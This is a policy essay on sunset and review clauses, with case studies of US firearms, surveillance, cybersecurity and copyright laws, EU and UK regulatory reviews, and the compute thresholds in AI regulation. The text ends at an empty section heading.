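Roberta Romano, whose "Iron Law" describes how crisis laws become hard to change, wants a sunset clause on every major financial law that Congress passes in a crisis. She argues that such a clause "loosens the institutional stickiness of the status quo". The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate During a Financial Crisis* summarizes her four-step plan.

1. Congress sets an expiry date five or six years ahead and writes into the law the criteria for judging it. The regulations that carry out the law get an expiry date too.
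2. When the date arrives, Congress and the president appoint a panel of independent experts to assess the results against those criteria.
3. The panel recommends repealing, replacing or renewing the law.
4. Congress must vote on the recommendation.

Romano would also let some firms apply for waivers, so that regulators could compare them with firms that still followed the rule. She admits that the firms with the heaviest burdens would be most likely to apply, which would skew the comparison. She relies on the later review to correct for this.

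Romano and Levin (2021) argue in *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy* that legislators who have to reenact a law can revise it as conditions change, much as mutation and recombination produce new variants in nature. The comparison is helpful but generous to legislatures, because evolution needs variation and renewing the same text with a later date produces none.

### A law against plastic pistols

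The Undetectable Firearms Act of 1988 is a nearly pure example of copying. The founding fear was the Glock, an Austrian pistol with a plastic frame. Newspapers called it the "Hijacker Special" after reports that the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi wanted to order hundreds, according to The Trace (2024), a news site that covers gun violence. The Congressional Research Service's *The Undetectable Firearms Act* (2024) quotes a 1986 press report about a Pentagon security expert who set out to show how easily one could be sneaked onto an airliner, and adds that the same metal detectors and operators often missed all-metal pistols.

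Congress required every gun to be at least as detectable to a walk-through metal detector as 3.7 ounces of stainless steel, and its main parts to show their true shape on an airport X-ray machine. Violators face up to five years in prison. The Act did not ban any mass-produced gun then on sale, including the Glock.

The steel is a proxy for whether a guard will notice the gun, but it does not have to be part of the working mechanism. A maker can comply by attaching a removable steel block to a plastic gun. Someone could remove the block on the way to the airport, and the metal detector might then miss the gun, though carrying it would be a crime. This mattered little in 1988. Senator Charles Schumer said in 2013 that he had thought plastic guns were "the thing of science fiction" when the law was passed, but by 2013 people were making them with 3D printers.

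The Act's sunset clause originally gave it ten years. Congress has renewed it four times:

- *1998.* A large spending law extended the limit to 15 years.
- *2003.* U.S. Congress' *Public Law 108–174* (2003) replaced "15" with "25" and tidied some cross-references.
- *2013.* U.S. Congress' *Public Law 113–57* (2013) replaced "25" with "35" and changed nothing else.
- *2024.* Another spending package kept the Act in force until March 8, 2031, the date that Counsel Stack gives in its notes to the federal code.

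None of the renewals of the Undetectable Firearms Act updated its metal test for 3D-printed guns, although Congress knew about the problem in 2013. On December 9 of that year, Senator Bill Nelson told colleagues that the law would expire at midnight and that computer technology had advanced (Congressional Record, *Extending the Undetectable Firearms Act of 1988*, 2013). Senator Schumer wanted to require at least one part of the firing mechanism to contain detectable metal that could not be removed.

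The National Rifle Association (NRA), the main American gun lobby, did not oppose the extension. But it backed the Senate Republicans who blocked the update, according to the Associated Press' *Congress renews undetectable gun ban just in time* (2013). The House had also refused to pass tougher provisions, Ferraro's *U.S. Senate extends gun ban; rejects bid address 3-D plastic firearms* (2013) reports. Schumer accepted the House bill because the alternative was no law at all. He told reporters it was "better than nothing, but not by much", as quoted in MPR News' *House votes to renew all-plastic gun ban* (2013).

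Ten years later, supporters tried to remove the sunset clause. The Senate passed a permanent version of the Act in the 2023 defense bill, but negotiators dropped it when they reconciled that bill with the House's, according to *Reed, Grassley Lead Effort to Renew the Undetectable Firearms Act*, from Senator Jack Reed's office. Congress then extended the Act for short periods through temporary funding bills until the 2024 package.

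The outdated test has probably done little harm so far. A 2021 Justice Department audit found blueprints for printed guns that could hypothetically be undetectable, but a smuggler would have to remove the metal firing pin, take the gun apart and carry it through in pieces. Rick Vasquez, a former firearms expert at the federal agency that enforces gun laws, told The Trace that enforcement is largely symbolic because modern screening can also detect nonmetallic threats. Between 2000 and 2016, federal prosecutors brought no case in which the ban was among the five leading charges. However, courts convicted 146 people under its penalty provision between 2000 and 2022.

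The sunset clause made Congress vote on the Act, but it did not make anyone fix the test. Still, letting the Act expire would have been worse than renewing it unchanged. The Congressional Research Service warned in 2024 that expiry would make it legal to produce and sell printed guns that existing screening might miss. Stanford law professor John Donohue also thinks the Act deters gun companies from designing weapons to beat detectors.

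### Phone records and Section 215

Congress also put sunset clauses on several surveillance powers it granted after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let investigators ask a secret court to order a company to hand over "any tangible thing" relevant to a terrorism or foreign intelligence investigation. Previously, they could get records from only four kinds of business, including hotels and vehicle rental companies. Liu (2021), in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*, suggests that Congress added the expiry date, originally the end of 2005, out of concern for civil liberties.

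Congress then extended Section 215 several times, eventually to June 1, 2015. The first extension lasted only about five weeks. The renewal that ran to the end of 2009 required investigators to give facts showing that the records were relevant. It also required one of three senior FBI officials to approve requests for library records, which librarians had campaigned to protect. The other extensions essentially only moved the expiration date.

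In the summer of 2013, leaks by the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Section 215 to collect phone records in bulk. The public had not learned this from any of the renewal debates. Congress could not agree before the next deadline, and the power lapsed for one day. On June 2, 2015, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which restored the power with new limits on what the government could collect.

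Section 215 expired again on March 15, 2020. The House had passed a renewal a few days earlier, with modest reforms and, as EFF complained, without committee work or floor amendments. The Senate passed its own version 80 to 16 that May, according to JD Supra's *House Expected to Consider Senate-Amended FISA Reauthorization Bill on May 27* (2020). The chambers never passed the same text, so Section 215 stayed expired even though each had voted to keep some form of it. Liu reports that Congress still had not renewed it a year later. Investigators could still use it in cases that had begun before the deadline.

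### Section 702 lapses, and collection continues

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is a broader power that lets agencies collect the calls and emails of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies. A court approves the general procedures for up to a year at a time, but not each target. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), on the privacy site anoni.net. The agencies also collect messages between those targets and Americans, which the FBI can search without a warrant.

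A sunset clause gives both those who want to restrict a law and those who want to expand it a chance to amend it. Every renewal of Section 702 since 2008 has included a new expiry date, and Congress has generally used renewals to amend the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). The 2024 renewal required annual training for FBI staff who search the data and closer oversight of searches involving politicians, journalists or religious groups. It also added drug trafficking to the subjects on which agencies may collect intelligence.

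The FBI reports that its searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The 2024 renewal probably did not cause all of the decline, since it wrote into law approval procedures that the FBI already used. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026) counts 56 changes in the law and reports that supporters and critics disagree about how to interpret the numbers.

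The 2024 law extended Section 702 for two years, until April 20, 2026. That month Republican leaders failed to pass either a five-year renewal or the 18-month one President Trump wanted, and Congress extended the power to April 30, according to Michigan Public (2026). Hours before that deadline, the House voted 261 to 111 to extend it for another 45 days, Michigan Public reported. Then Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, to oversee the intelligence agencies. Democrats refused to extend the power while Pulte was the choice, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026), and it lapsed on June 12.

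Collection continued after the lapse because the court had reportedly approved a new one-year authorization in March. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders remain valid until they expire. The Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, calculates that they will expire on March 17, 2027. Congress is still negotiating, and unless it renews the law by then, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target.

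Days before the lapse, two senior Republican senators urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio in a letter to have officials draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. After September 11, the Bush administration at first ran similar surveillance outside FISA, under its own legal theories. If a president again relies on executive power, an expiry that civil liberties groups wanted could leave Americans with fewer legal protections than the old law gave them.

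In November 2026, supporters in both parties tried to revive Section 702 before the new Congress arrived. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to add it to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as essential. EFF and more than 25 other groups, who want agencies to get a warrant before searching for Americans' messages, objected that this would avoid proper debate. Senator Ron Wyden, a longtime critic, said that reform now has "a huge following on both sides of the aisle" (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). As of November 18, negotiators had not settled whether the defense bill would include Section 702.

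### A cyber law that hardly anyone opposes

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust suits, when they share warnings about hacking with the government or one another. It passed with support from both parties and included a ten-year sunset clause. By autumn 2025 legislators were making progress on a replacement, according to Computer Weekly (2026), but the government shut down on October 1 in a dispute over funding, and the Act lapsed.

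Congress restored the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 without amendment on November 12, 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). That extension ended on January 30, 2026, and the Act lapsed again until President Trump signed a spending bill on February 3 (Orrick, *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill*, 2026). The bill changed only the expiry date (Inside Privacy, 2026), although it made the renewal retroactive to the first expiry (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). A further stopgap moved the expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

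The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act and will not support a long renewal without an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses Paul of confusing the Act with a federal cybersecurity agency that has the same initials. Paul's complaint concerns government conduct but has little to do with sharing warnings about hackers.

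The lapses seem to have done limited damage. Michael Daniel, who leads a group of companies that share this information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers. He thinks the Act needs new definitions to cover threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies an AI model's abilities by training another model on its answers. He wants a medium-length renewal of the current text to give Congress time to write them. So far, Congress has repeatedly passed short extensions instead of using the ten-year deadline to revise the Act.

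### When a deadline brings repair

The table sorts the main outcomes for the four laws.

| Outcome | Examples |
|---|---|
| Expiry | Section 215, from March 2020 |
| Renewal unchanged, or nearly so | Firearms Act in 1998, 2003, 2013 and 2024; Section 215 in December 2019; Section 702 twice in April 2026; cyber law in November 2025, February 2026 and September 2026 |
| Renewal with repair | Section 215 for the period to 2009, and again in 2015; Section 702 in 2024 |
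| Accidental lapse | Section 215 for a day in 2015; Section 702 from June 2026; cyber law for six weeks in 2025 and four days in 2026 |

A lapse counts as accidental here if most members of Congress appeared to want a renewal but Congress failed to agree on one. By that test, the 2020 lapse of Section 215 was accidental too, and it became permanent because nobody reversed it. None of the four cases involved Congress examining a law, finding it outdated and deliberately letting it expire.

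Congress repaired expiring laws when critics had a specific complaint and feared a lapse less than the law's supporters did. Librarians had objected to one use of Section 215, and Snowden's leaks had exposed another. In 2024, critics of Section 702 objected to the FBI's warrantless searches. The intelligence agencies badly wanted to keep these powers, which gave the critics leverage. In 2013, by contrast, the senators who wanted to repair the gun law were also the ones most afraid of losing it, so their opponents could offer a renewal without changes and wait.

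Being willing to let a law lapse is not enough to force a change to it. Paul is willing to let the cyber law lapse, but the other side won't accept his amendment, and each stopgap extension reduces the pressure to settle. The old court orders also reduce that pressure for Section 702.

The four cases fit this explanation, but they are weak evidence for a general rule. All four are American federal laws, and three concern national security. They are also prominent, and their outcomes were already known, so it is easy to find a pattern in them. Snowden's leaks might have led to reform without a deadline, and nobody can compare the same law with and without a sunset clause.

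These cases also don't test Romano's full plan. Their sunset clauses set dates but lacked her combination of written criteria, an expert panel and a required vote on the panel's advice. A required vote might have helped the cyber law, because one chairman has blocked its long renewal. But a later Congress could repeal or ignore the requirement, since one Congress cannot bind the next.

Outside these four laws, the American sunset movement began in 1976, when Colorado passed a law that ended state agencies on a schedule unless legislators renewed them. Many other states followed, and some later dropped the system. A sunset date puts pressure on a legislature only if something valuable stops when the date passes, and Congress often keeps funding programs after their authorizations have expired. Australia's federal regulations generally expire after ten years, but ministers can remake them without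 a new act of Parliament, which makes an accidental lapse easier to avoid.

### Who gains from a deadline

John Coffee argued against Romano that the financial industry would capture any later review. Repeated renewals favor groups with permanent lobbyists, who can be there for every deadline, while the people a law protects may not know it is about to expire. The NRA's success in 2013 seems to support him.

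But the NRA could have blocked the update just as easily if the law had been permanent. Without a sunset clause, Schumer might not have got a vote on it at all. Money has not decided the other cases either. Major business groups have been pressing for a ten-year renewal of the cyber law (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). They include banks and utilities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*), but one senator has held them off for more than a year. On surveillance, the deadlines gave civil liberties groups bargaining power against agencies with far greater resources.

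The objection is stronger for laws that restrict a rich industry, such as Dodd-Frank. A sunset clause helps whoever wants the law to end, because that side wins if Congress does nothing. Companies that dislike a safety rule would only need to delay its renewal, perhaps with the help of one friendly committee chairman. The surveillance law restrained the government very little, and the cyber law gave companies protections they wanted, so neither tests this danger. The gun law is only a partial test, because the main gun lobby accepted its renewal.

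Romano's required vote would make such delay harder. Congress could also protect a safety law by letting the old rule continue for a limited time if the vote comes late. That would weaken the deadline, as the surviving court orders have done for Section 702, but it would keep an industry from getting rid of a rule merely by delaying the vote.

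## How review clauses have performed

A review clause requires officials to evaluate a law by a set date, but the law stays in force whatever they find. This avoids accidental lapses like those that sunset clauses have caused in Congress, but it also removes the pressure of an expiry date, since the law's supporters can ignore the report.

A review clause can fail because officials don't do the review, because they do it badly, or because legislators ignore a good one. The European Union and the United Kingdom both routinely order reviews, and researchers have counted the results.

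### Whether the reviews happen

Review clauses are common in EU law. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's financial watchdog, examined 34 laws adopted between mid-2014 and the end of 2016 and found review clauses in 32 of them (*Ex-post review of EU legislation*, 2018). The wording was often vague. Some clauses required a "review", others a "review of all elements" or a report on "application", with no common definitions to distinguish these terms.

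Of the 85 reviews that the auditors checked for timing, 69 missed the deadline, and the average delay was just over a year. Lateness was often a minor fault, because national governments had been slow to put the laws into effect or to report on them. The European Commission, which carries out most of these reviews, also recommends waiting for three full years of data before an evaluation.

Van Voorst's dissertation, *Ex-post legislative evaluations in the European Commission* (2018), found that the Commission had never evaluated 58% of the major laws the EU adopted between 2000 and 2004. The Commission was more likely to evaluate laws that leave national governments more freedom in applying them, which suggests that it did so partly to check whether those governments were complying. A review with that aim may miss that the condition that triggers the law is out of date.

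Mastenbroek, van Voorst and Meuwese (2016), in *Closing the regulatory cycle*, found that the European Commission mostly evaluates laws when it has a legal duty to, and seldom on its own initiative. *Enforcement tool or strategic instrument* (van Voorst and Mastenbroek, 2017) found in a statistical analysis that a review clause made an evaluation more likely, as did the type and complexity of the law.

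Britain has a broader duty under a 2015 Act, which requires departments to provide for reviews when they make regulations. A review is overdue once the regulation is five years old. Before that Act, the record was poor. UK Parliament's *What happened next* reports a National Audit Office study of regulations from 2005 that had come with an *impact assessment*, an official forecast of a proposed rule's effects. Four years later, departments had fully reviewed only 29% of them and had not evaluated 46% at all.

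The Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent body that checks the British government's evidence on regulation, found little improvement. Its *Lack of government action could be leaving ineffective or out of date* (2024) reports that the committee had seen 30 reviews since December 2020 and would have expected about 140. The expected figure is rough because it is the number of new impact assessments the committee had examined in the same period, which covered regulations not yet due for review.

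In April 2025 the committee began publishing a league table of departments with overdue reviews. The number of overdue reviews fell from more than 80 to 47 by December, so embarrassment seems to have prompted departments to act where the legal duty had not. But RPC's *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026) reports that the number was still 47 in May 2026, because more reviews had become overdue while departments worked on the old ones. The table shows what some departments had promised.

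| Department | Promised date for clearing its backlog | Overdue in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | (not given) | 0 |
| Environment, Food and Rural Affairs | "Earliest opportunity" | 1 |
| Energy Security and Net Zero | Autumn 2025, then April 2026 | 5 |
| Business and Trade | July 2025, then April 2026 | 5 |
| Housing, Communities and Local Government | November 2026 | 6 |
| Transport | June 2025, then no date | 9 |

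The Department for Business and Trade, which missed both its dates, also collects the figures for the whole government.

These two systems are probably better than most. Research for the European auditors found that only 14 of the 32 countries studied had clear guidelines and responsibilities for reviewing laws.

### Whether they are any good

Van Voorst also scored the Commission's evaluations against nine basic standards of method, and the average score was 5.6. Most evaluations drew on a sound mix of sources but did not explain their methods well enough for anyone to repeat the work. Evaluations by outside consultants scored significantly higher than those by the Commission's own staff, probably because the consultants had more technical expertise.

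Recent evaluations are no better. The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board checks the quality of its impact assessments and some of its evaluations. *EU conference shows the need to improve quality of evaluations* (2025), an article by Sweden's regulatory watchdog, Regelrådet, reports that the Board judged the quality of evaluations to be at an all-time low in 2024. Many relied on the opinions of small groups who had volunteered to respond, and their conclusions often did not match the evidence. The Board sees few evaluations each year, only eight in 2023 according to its *RSB Annual Report 2023*, so a few bad ones can lower the average.

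A department has to resubmit an impact assessment if the Board rejects it, but it does not have to resubmit a rejected evaluation. The Commission is therefore stricter about forecasts of a law's effects than about evidence of its effects so far.

### Whether they change the law

When the European Commission proposes to amend a law, its impact assessment should draw on an evaluation of how the existing law has worked. *Towards a regulatory cycle* (van Golen and van Voorst, 2016) examined 225 impact assessments for amendments from 2003 to 2014 and found that only 33 had used such an evaluation. Evaluations went unused unless they were finished before work on the impact assessment began.

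The auditors found more recent practice much better. The Commission based 27 of the 32 legislative proposals in its 2017 program on earlier reviews. Some of the improvement may come from a difference in counting, since a proposal can follow a review without using it much. Bruegel's *Better regulation in the European Union needs a fresh start* (2026), a policy brief from a Brussels think tank, reports the Scrutiny Board's view that at most a third of evaluations are good enough to inform the impact assessment that follows.

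Both counts start from new proposals, so they miss every review that wasn't followed by one. Of 88 finished reviews that the auditors read, 79 clearly stated what the Commission had concluded or would do next. But none of the four Commission departments in the sample routinely reported whether it had done what it said it would. The European Parliament and the national governments can amend a law only after the Commission proposes a change, but they can press for a proposal. Of 77 reports they received, Parliament reacted to 17 within six months and the governments to 27, although they may have used others later.

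According to Bruegel, officials are reluctant to follow up even a good evaluation partly because doing so can mean reopening a law that took long and divisive negotiations, as many environmental and food safety laws did. Van Voorst found that evaluations had much less influence in fields that were not among the Commission's political priorities.

Car emissions show how much an ignored review can matter. EU law limited the pollution from new cars, which officials measured in a laboratory test as a proxy for pollution on the road. In November 2013 a Commission review acknowledged that the test "may not be fully representative of real world driving conditions" and that actual emissions exceeded the legal limits. Two months later the Commission published an impact assessment for a new law on vehicle emissions that took no account of this finding. In September 2015 American regulators revealed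 that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognize laboratory testing and clean up their exhaust only during the test. The review was about ordinary driving, not fraud, but a road test would have made the fraud much harder. Given the two-month gap, the impact assessment was probably almost complete when the review appeared, which fits the finding about timing.

### A ban on breaking digital locks

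The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 has a stronger kind of review, in which officials can themselves grant relief from its ban on breaking digital locks. The founding fear was piracy, as films and music were becoming digital and people could make perfect copies and send them around the world. Section 1201 made it illegal to bypass a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the scrambling on a DVD. It also banned trafficking in tools for doing so, which Congress had pictured as a pirate's "black box".

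The ban applied to locks on copyrighted works, and a lock worked as a proxy for piracy while most locked works were things like films and songs. But copyright also covers computer programs, and the ban became over-inclusive as manufacturers put locked programs into tractors, cars and hospital equipment. A farmer who gets past the lock on an engine's software to find out why the tractor won't start may be breaking the ban, although nobody is copying anything for sale. So may a researcher who unlocks a device to look for security flaws.

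Congress provided for some problems of this kind by letting the Librarian of Congress grant exemptions every three years. The Librarian can exempt a class of works if the ban is making it harder for people to use them lawfully, or is likely to in the next three years. The tenth round began in June 2026, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* gives the schedule.

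1. *Petitions.* The Office invited petitions on June 9, 2026, and accepted them until August 24. People could ask to renew an existing exemption or propose a new or wider one.
2. *Renewals.* Opponents had until September 28 to object. On October 28 the Office announced that it had reviewed 43 renewal petitions. Its head, the Register of Copyrights, would recommend renewing every existing exemption except one.
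3. *Evidence.* The Office sorted the remaining requests into ten classes. It set deadlines of December 7 for supporters' evidence, February 22, 2027, for opponents' and March 22 for replies.
4. *Advice.* The Register must consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, and then sends the Librarian a written recommendation with draft wording.
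5. *Decision.* The Librarian decides. The new exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030 and then expire.

The Librarian usually has little time to disagree with the Register. In the previous round, the Register sent her recommendation on October 18, 2024, and the exemptions took effect ten days later. The Librarian adopted the recommendation in full, granting more than two dozen exemptions, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

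The exemptions let documentary makers and teachers take excerpts from films, patients read the data from their own medical devices, researchers test for security flaws, and owners get past the locks on cars and tractors to repair them. None of these activities has much to do with piracy, the fear that prompted the ban, and the number of exemptions is a measure of how far the ban reaches beyond that fear.

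The one exemption that did not get a quick renewal in 2026 covers the repair of medical devices. Two industry groups had sued to make the Library of Congress revise it. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Fair Use Repairs On Med Device Software* reports that the federal appeals court in Washington rejected their challenge in September, ruling that using the devices' programs and data for repair was *fair use*, meaning copying that the law allows without permission. The next month the Office decided that opponents' objections to the renewal were serious enough that supporters must present their evidence again, a step the quick procedure spares them only when there are no serious objections.

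### Research on AI, refused in 2024

In the 2024 round, researchers asked for an exemption for "trustworthiness" research on AI systems. They wanted to study harmful outputs, such as biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing content. NTIA supported the exemption, but the Register recommended against it and the Librarian refused it.

The Register accepted that the subject was important. But she found that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own online platforms, not from the ban on breaking digital locks, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. She suggested that Congress or another agency might be better placed to address those difficulties. An official at the Office told reporters that the decision was not a judgment on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201" (IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office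 Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

The Register was probably right about the law. If a company closed a researcher's account for trying to make its chatbot produce defamatory text, an exemption from the ban on breaking locks would not make the company reopen it. The researcher might also worry about the computer crime law, which the Librarian has no power to change. Still, the refusal left the researchers with the same problem and no official who was obliged to consider it, because a review can address only the question set by its statute.

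### A permanent ban with temporary exceptions

A review round cannot change the ban itself, however strong the evidence. Congress let the Librarian of Congress make exceptions only to the rule against bypassing a lock, and only for three years at a time. The Librarian cannot make exceptions to the rule against trafficking in tools. A farmer with an exemption can therefore legally unlock a tractor, but few farmers can write a program to do it, and a company that sells them one may still be breaking the law.

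This arrangement is almost the opposite of a sunset clause. The ban lasts until Congress repeals it, but every exception expires unless somebody asks for it again, so the burden of asking falls on the people the ban was never meant to affect.

In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would move powers from the Library of Congress to the Register. Mullin (2026) criticized the bill on behalf of EFF in *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul*. Even if the Register gained the final say over exemptions, the ban they apply to would stay the same.

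### A record for later reform

Defenders of review clauses argue that a review is useful even if it leads to no immediate change, because it collects evidence in calm periods, which a legislature can use when it is ready to act. This would answer part of Romano's complaint that Congress legislates in a crisis with whatever remedy is available.

Europe's new law on gene-edited plants grew out of the Commission's 2021 study of the old directive. National governments had asked for that study after the 2018 court ruling, so it came from an existing demand for change rather than a routine review.

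The digital-lock ban is a closer test. American phone companies used to lock phones so they worked on only one network, and the Librarian had exempted owners who unlocked them from the ban. In the 2012 round, the Librarian ended the exemption for newly bought phones. More than 114,000 people signed a petition to the White House, and in 2014 Congress passed the Unlocking Consumer Choice and Wireless Competition Act, which canceled the 2012 decision and restored the 2010 exemption word for word.

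Congress could act quickly partly because the earlier round had already produced a tested text. But the pressure for reform came from phone owners who were angry about losing something they had, not from the record. The reform was narrow. It restored one temporary exemption and left the ban unchanged.

Without such anger, a good record can go unused. In 2017 the Copyright Office recommended, based on its experience of earlier rounds, that Congress create permanent exemptions for repair and for technology that reads text aloud to blind people. In the 2026 round, people who repair medical devices were still preparing evidence to keep a temporary exemption.

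## Counting computation: the numerical limits in AI rules

Officials who wrote rules for advanced AI in 2023 and 2024 had to decide which models to cover. Like the Board of Trade with its lifeboat table, they chose a measure of size, in this case the amount of computation used to train a model. A *compute threshold* is the amount at which a legal rule begins to apply. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ operations. An American executive order of October 2023 set one ten times higher, at 10²⁶, but the government revoked the order in January 2025.

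### What the number measures

Training an AI model means adjusting the billions of numbers inside it until it predicts its training data well. *Training compute* is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are mostly multiplications and additions. Suppose a company uses 20,000 chips for 116 days (about 10⁷ seconds), and each chip does 500 trillion useful operations a second. The total is 20,000 × (5 × 10¹⁴) × 10⁷ = 10²⁶ FLOP. The same chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in under 12 days.

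A company has to plan a large training run in advance, so it knows roughly how much computation the run will use before anyone has seen what the model can do. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives other reasons why regulators like this measure. Large runs need a lot of equipment and electricity, which makes them hard to hide. Governments can also restrict who gets the chips, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy.

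The first AI rules were written around a fear of very large training runs. Only a few companies could afford them, and bigger runs had kept producing more capable models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that a model trained with more computation than any before it may have abilities that are hard to predict. Limits on training compute, like the 500 kg and 300 km limits on drones, were a proxy for a danger nobody could measure directly.

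The largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in training, so the European limit already covered the leading models, while the American limit did not yet cover any. The first model known to pass the American limit of 10²⁶ was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. *Intolerable Risk*, published the next month, still described 10²⁶ as beyond the largest models.

In Europe, developers above the threshold must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The American order required only reports. It also covered cloud companies with computing clusters faster than 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster that fast could in theory finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days.

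Training compute is much harder for outsiders to measure than for developers. Ansari points out that neither the European nor the American rule included an independent way to check a company's figures. The research group Epoch AI keeps a public list of large models and estimates their compute from test scores when developers publish too little. For models with known totals, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33 models above 10²⁵ operations and another 22 that it could not confidently place below that threshold.

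### A line that better methods slip under

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to produce today and better methods cut that threefold every year, it will take 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. After about 2.1 years (log 10 ÷ log 3), it will take 10²⁵, and from then on a developer can produce the same ability without exceeding the European threshold.

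Threefold is close to an influential 2024 estimate of 2.83 times a year, but more recent estimates for training are mostly faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined scores from 38 tests to put 179 models on one scale of ability. It used three families of Meta's Llama models, each built with one set of methods at several sizes, to estimate how much ability extra computation adds by itself. It attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to better methods. Its central estimate is that the computation needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, with a range from no fall to fiftyfold.

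Ho (2026), one of the team, later raised his best guess to tenfold in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, to allow for the further training that developers now give a model after the main run. He warned that the figure might vary from day to day. MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, published a high estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. That estimate depends on how the author weighted different ability levels.

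The newest figure is lower, at about 2.5 times a year. Tadepalli got it by pooling four estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026). His main source, however, measures the computation needed to run a model at a given ability, while the legal thresholds count the computation used to train one.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for 10²⁶ to become 10²⁵ |
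|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, mostly for running models | 2.5 times | 2.5 years |
| Worked example | 3 times | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate for training | 6 times | 1.3 years |
| Ho, best guess for training | 10 times | 1 year |
| MIRI, high estimate for training | 60 times | 7 months |

The sixfold rate is probably the best one to use, since it comes from a measurement of training and lies between the extremes. At that rate, a danger that first appeared in a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would appear in runs below the European threshold about two and a half years later, whereas the lifeboat table stayed in force for eighteen years.

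The thresholds may become outdated more slowly if, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests, much of the measured gain comes from a few methods that save more computation in larger runs. In one experiment, a modern design needed 6.3 times less computation than an older one in a tiny run and 26 times less in a run thirty times larger. A developer who stayed below a threshold would then miss part of the benefit. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the paper extrapolated only to 10²³, a hundred times below the European threshold. Ho also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which he thinks is easier to explain by better data than by methods that depend on scale.

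### Ability that training compute does not count

Developers can also add ability after the main training run, by running more computation each time somebody uses the model. The model can reason at length before it answers, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. In a later paper, *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) estimates that an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that uses these techniques. He compared the European Act, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary code, and found that none of them covers the computation done while a model is in use.

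DistilBERT, an early small model trained on a larger model's answers (a method called distillation), kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% as much training compute. If regulators count only the smaller model's own training, they miss most of the computation that produced its ability.

*Fine-tuning* is extra training that adapts a finished model to a narrower purpose, and usually takes little computation. It can also remove safeguards that the original developer built in. A threshold that counts only the new training will miss these changes. If it counts the original training too, a small firm that adapts a large, freely available model could face rules meant for the company that built it.

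There is good evidence that capable models can fall below the line. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's o4-mini probably took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, because it is small. Yet it scores 2.47 on Ho and colleagues' scale of ability, higher than the original GPT-4 (1.60), which Epoch AI puts at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the much larger GPT-4.5 (2.09). Ranking models by compute can also mislead above the line. Epoch AI reports in *AI software progress* that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had concentrated on extra training for a smaller model, but GPT-5 scores higher, at 2.65.

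Although these scores measure general ability and do not establish that o4-mini was dangerous, they show that the European rule presumes a serious risk from a weak 2023 model but not from a much better 2025 model.

### More models above the line

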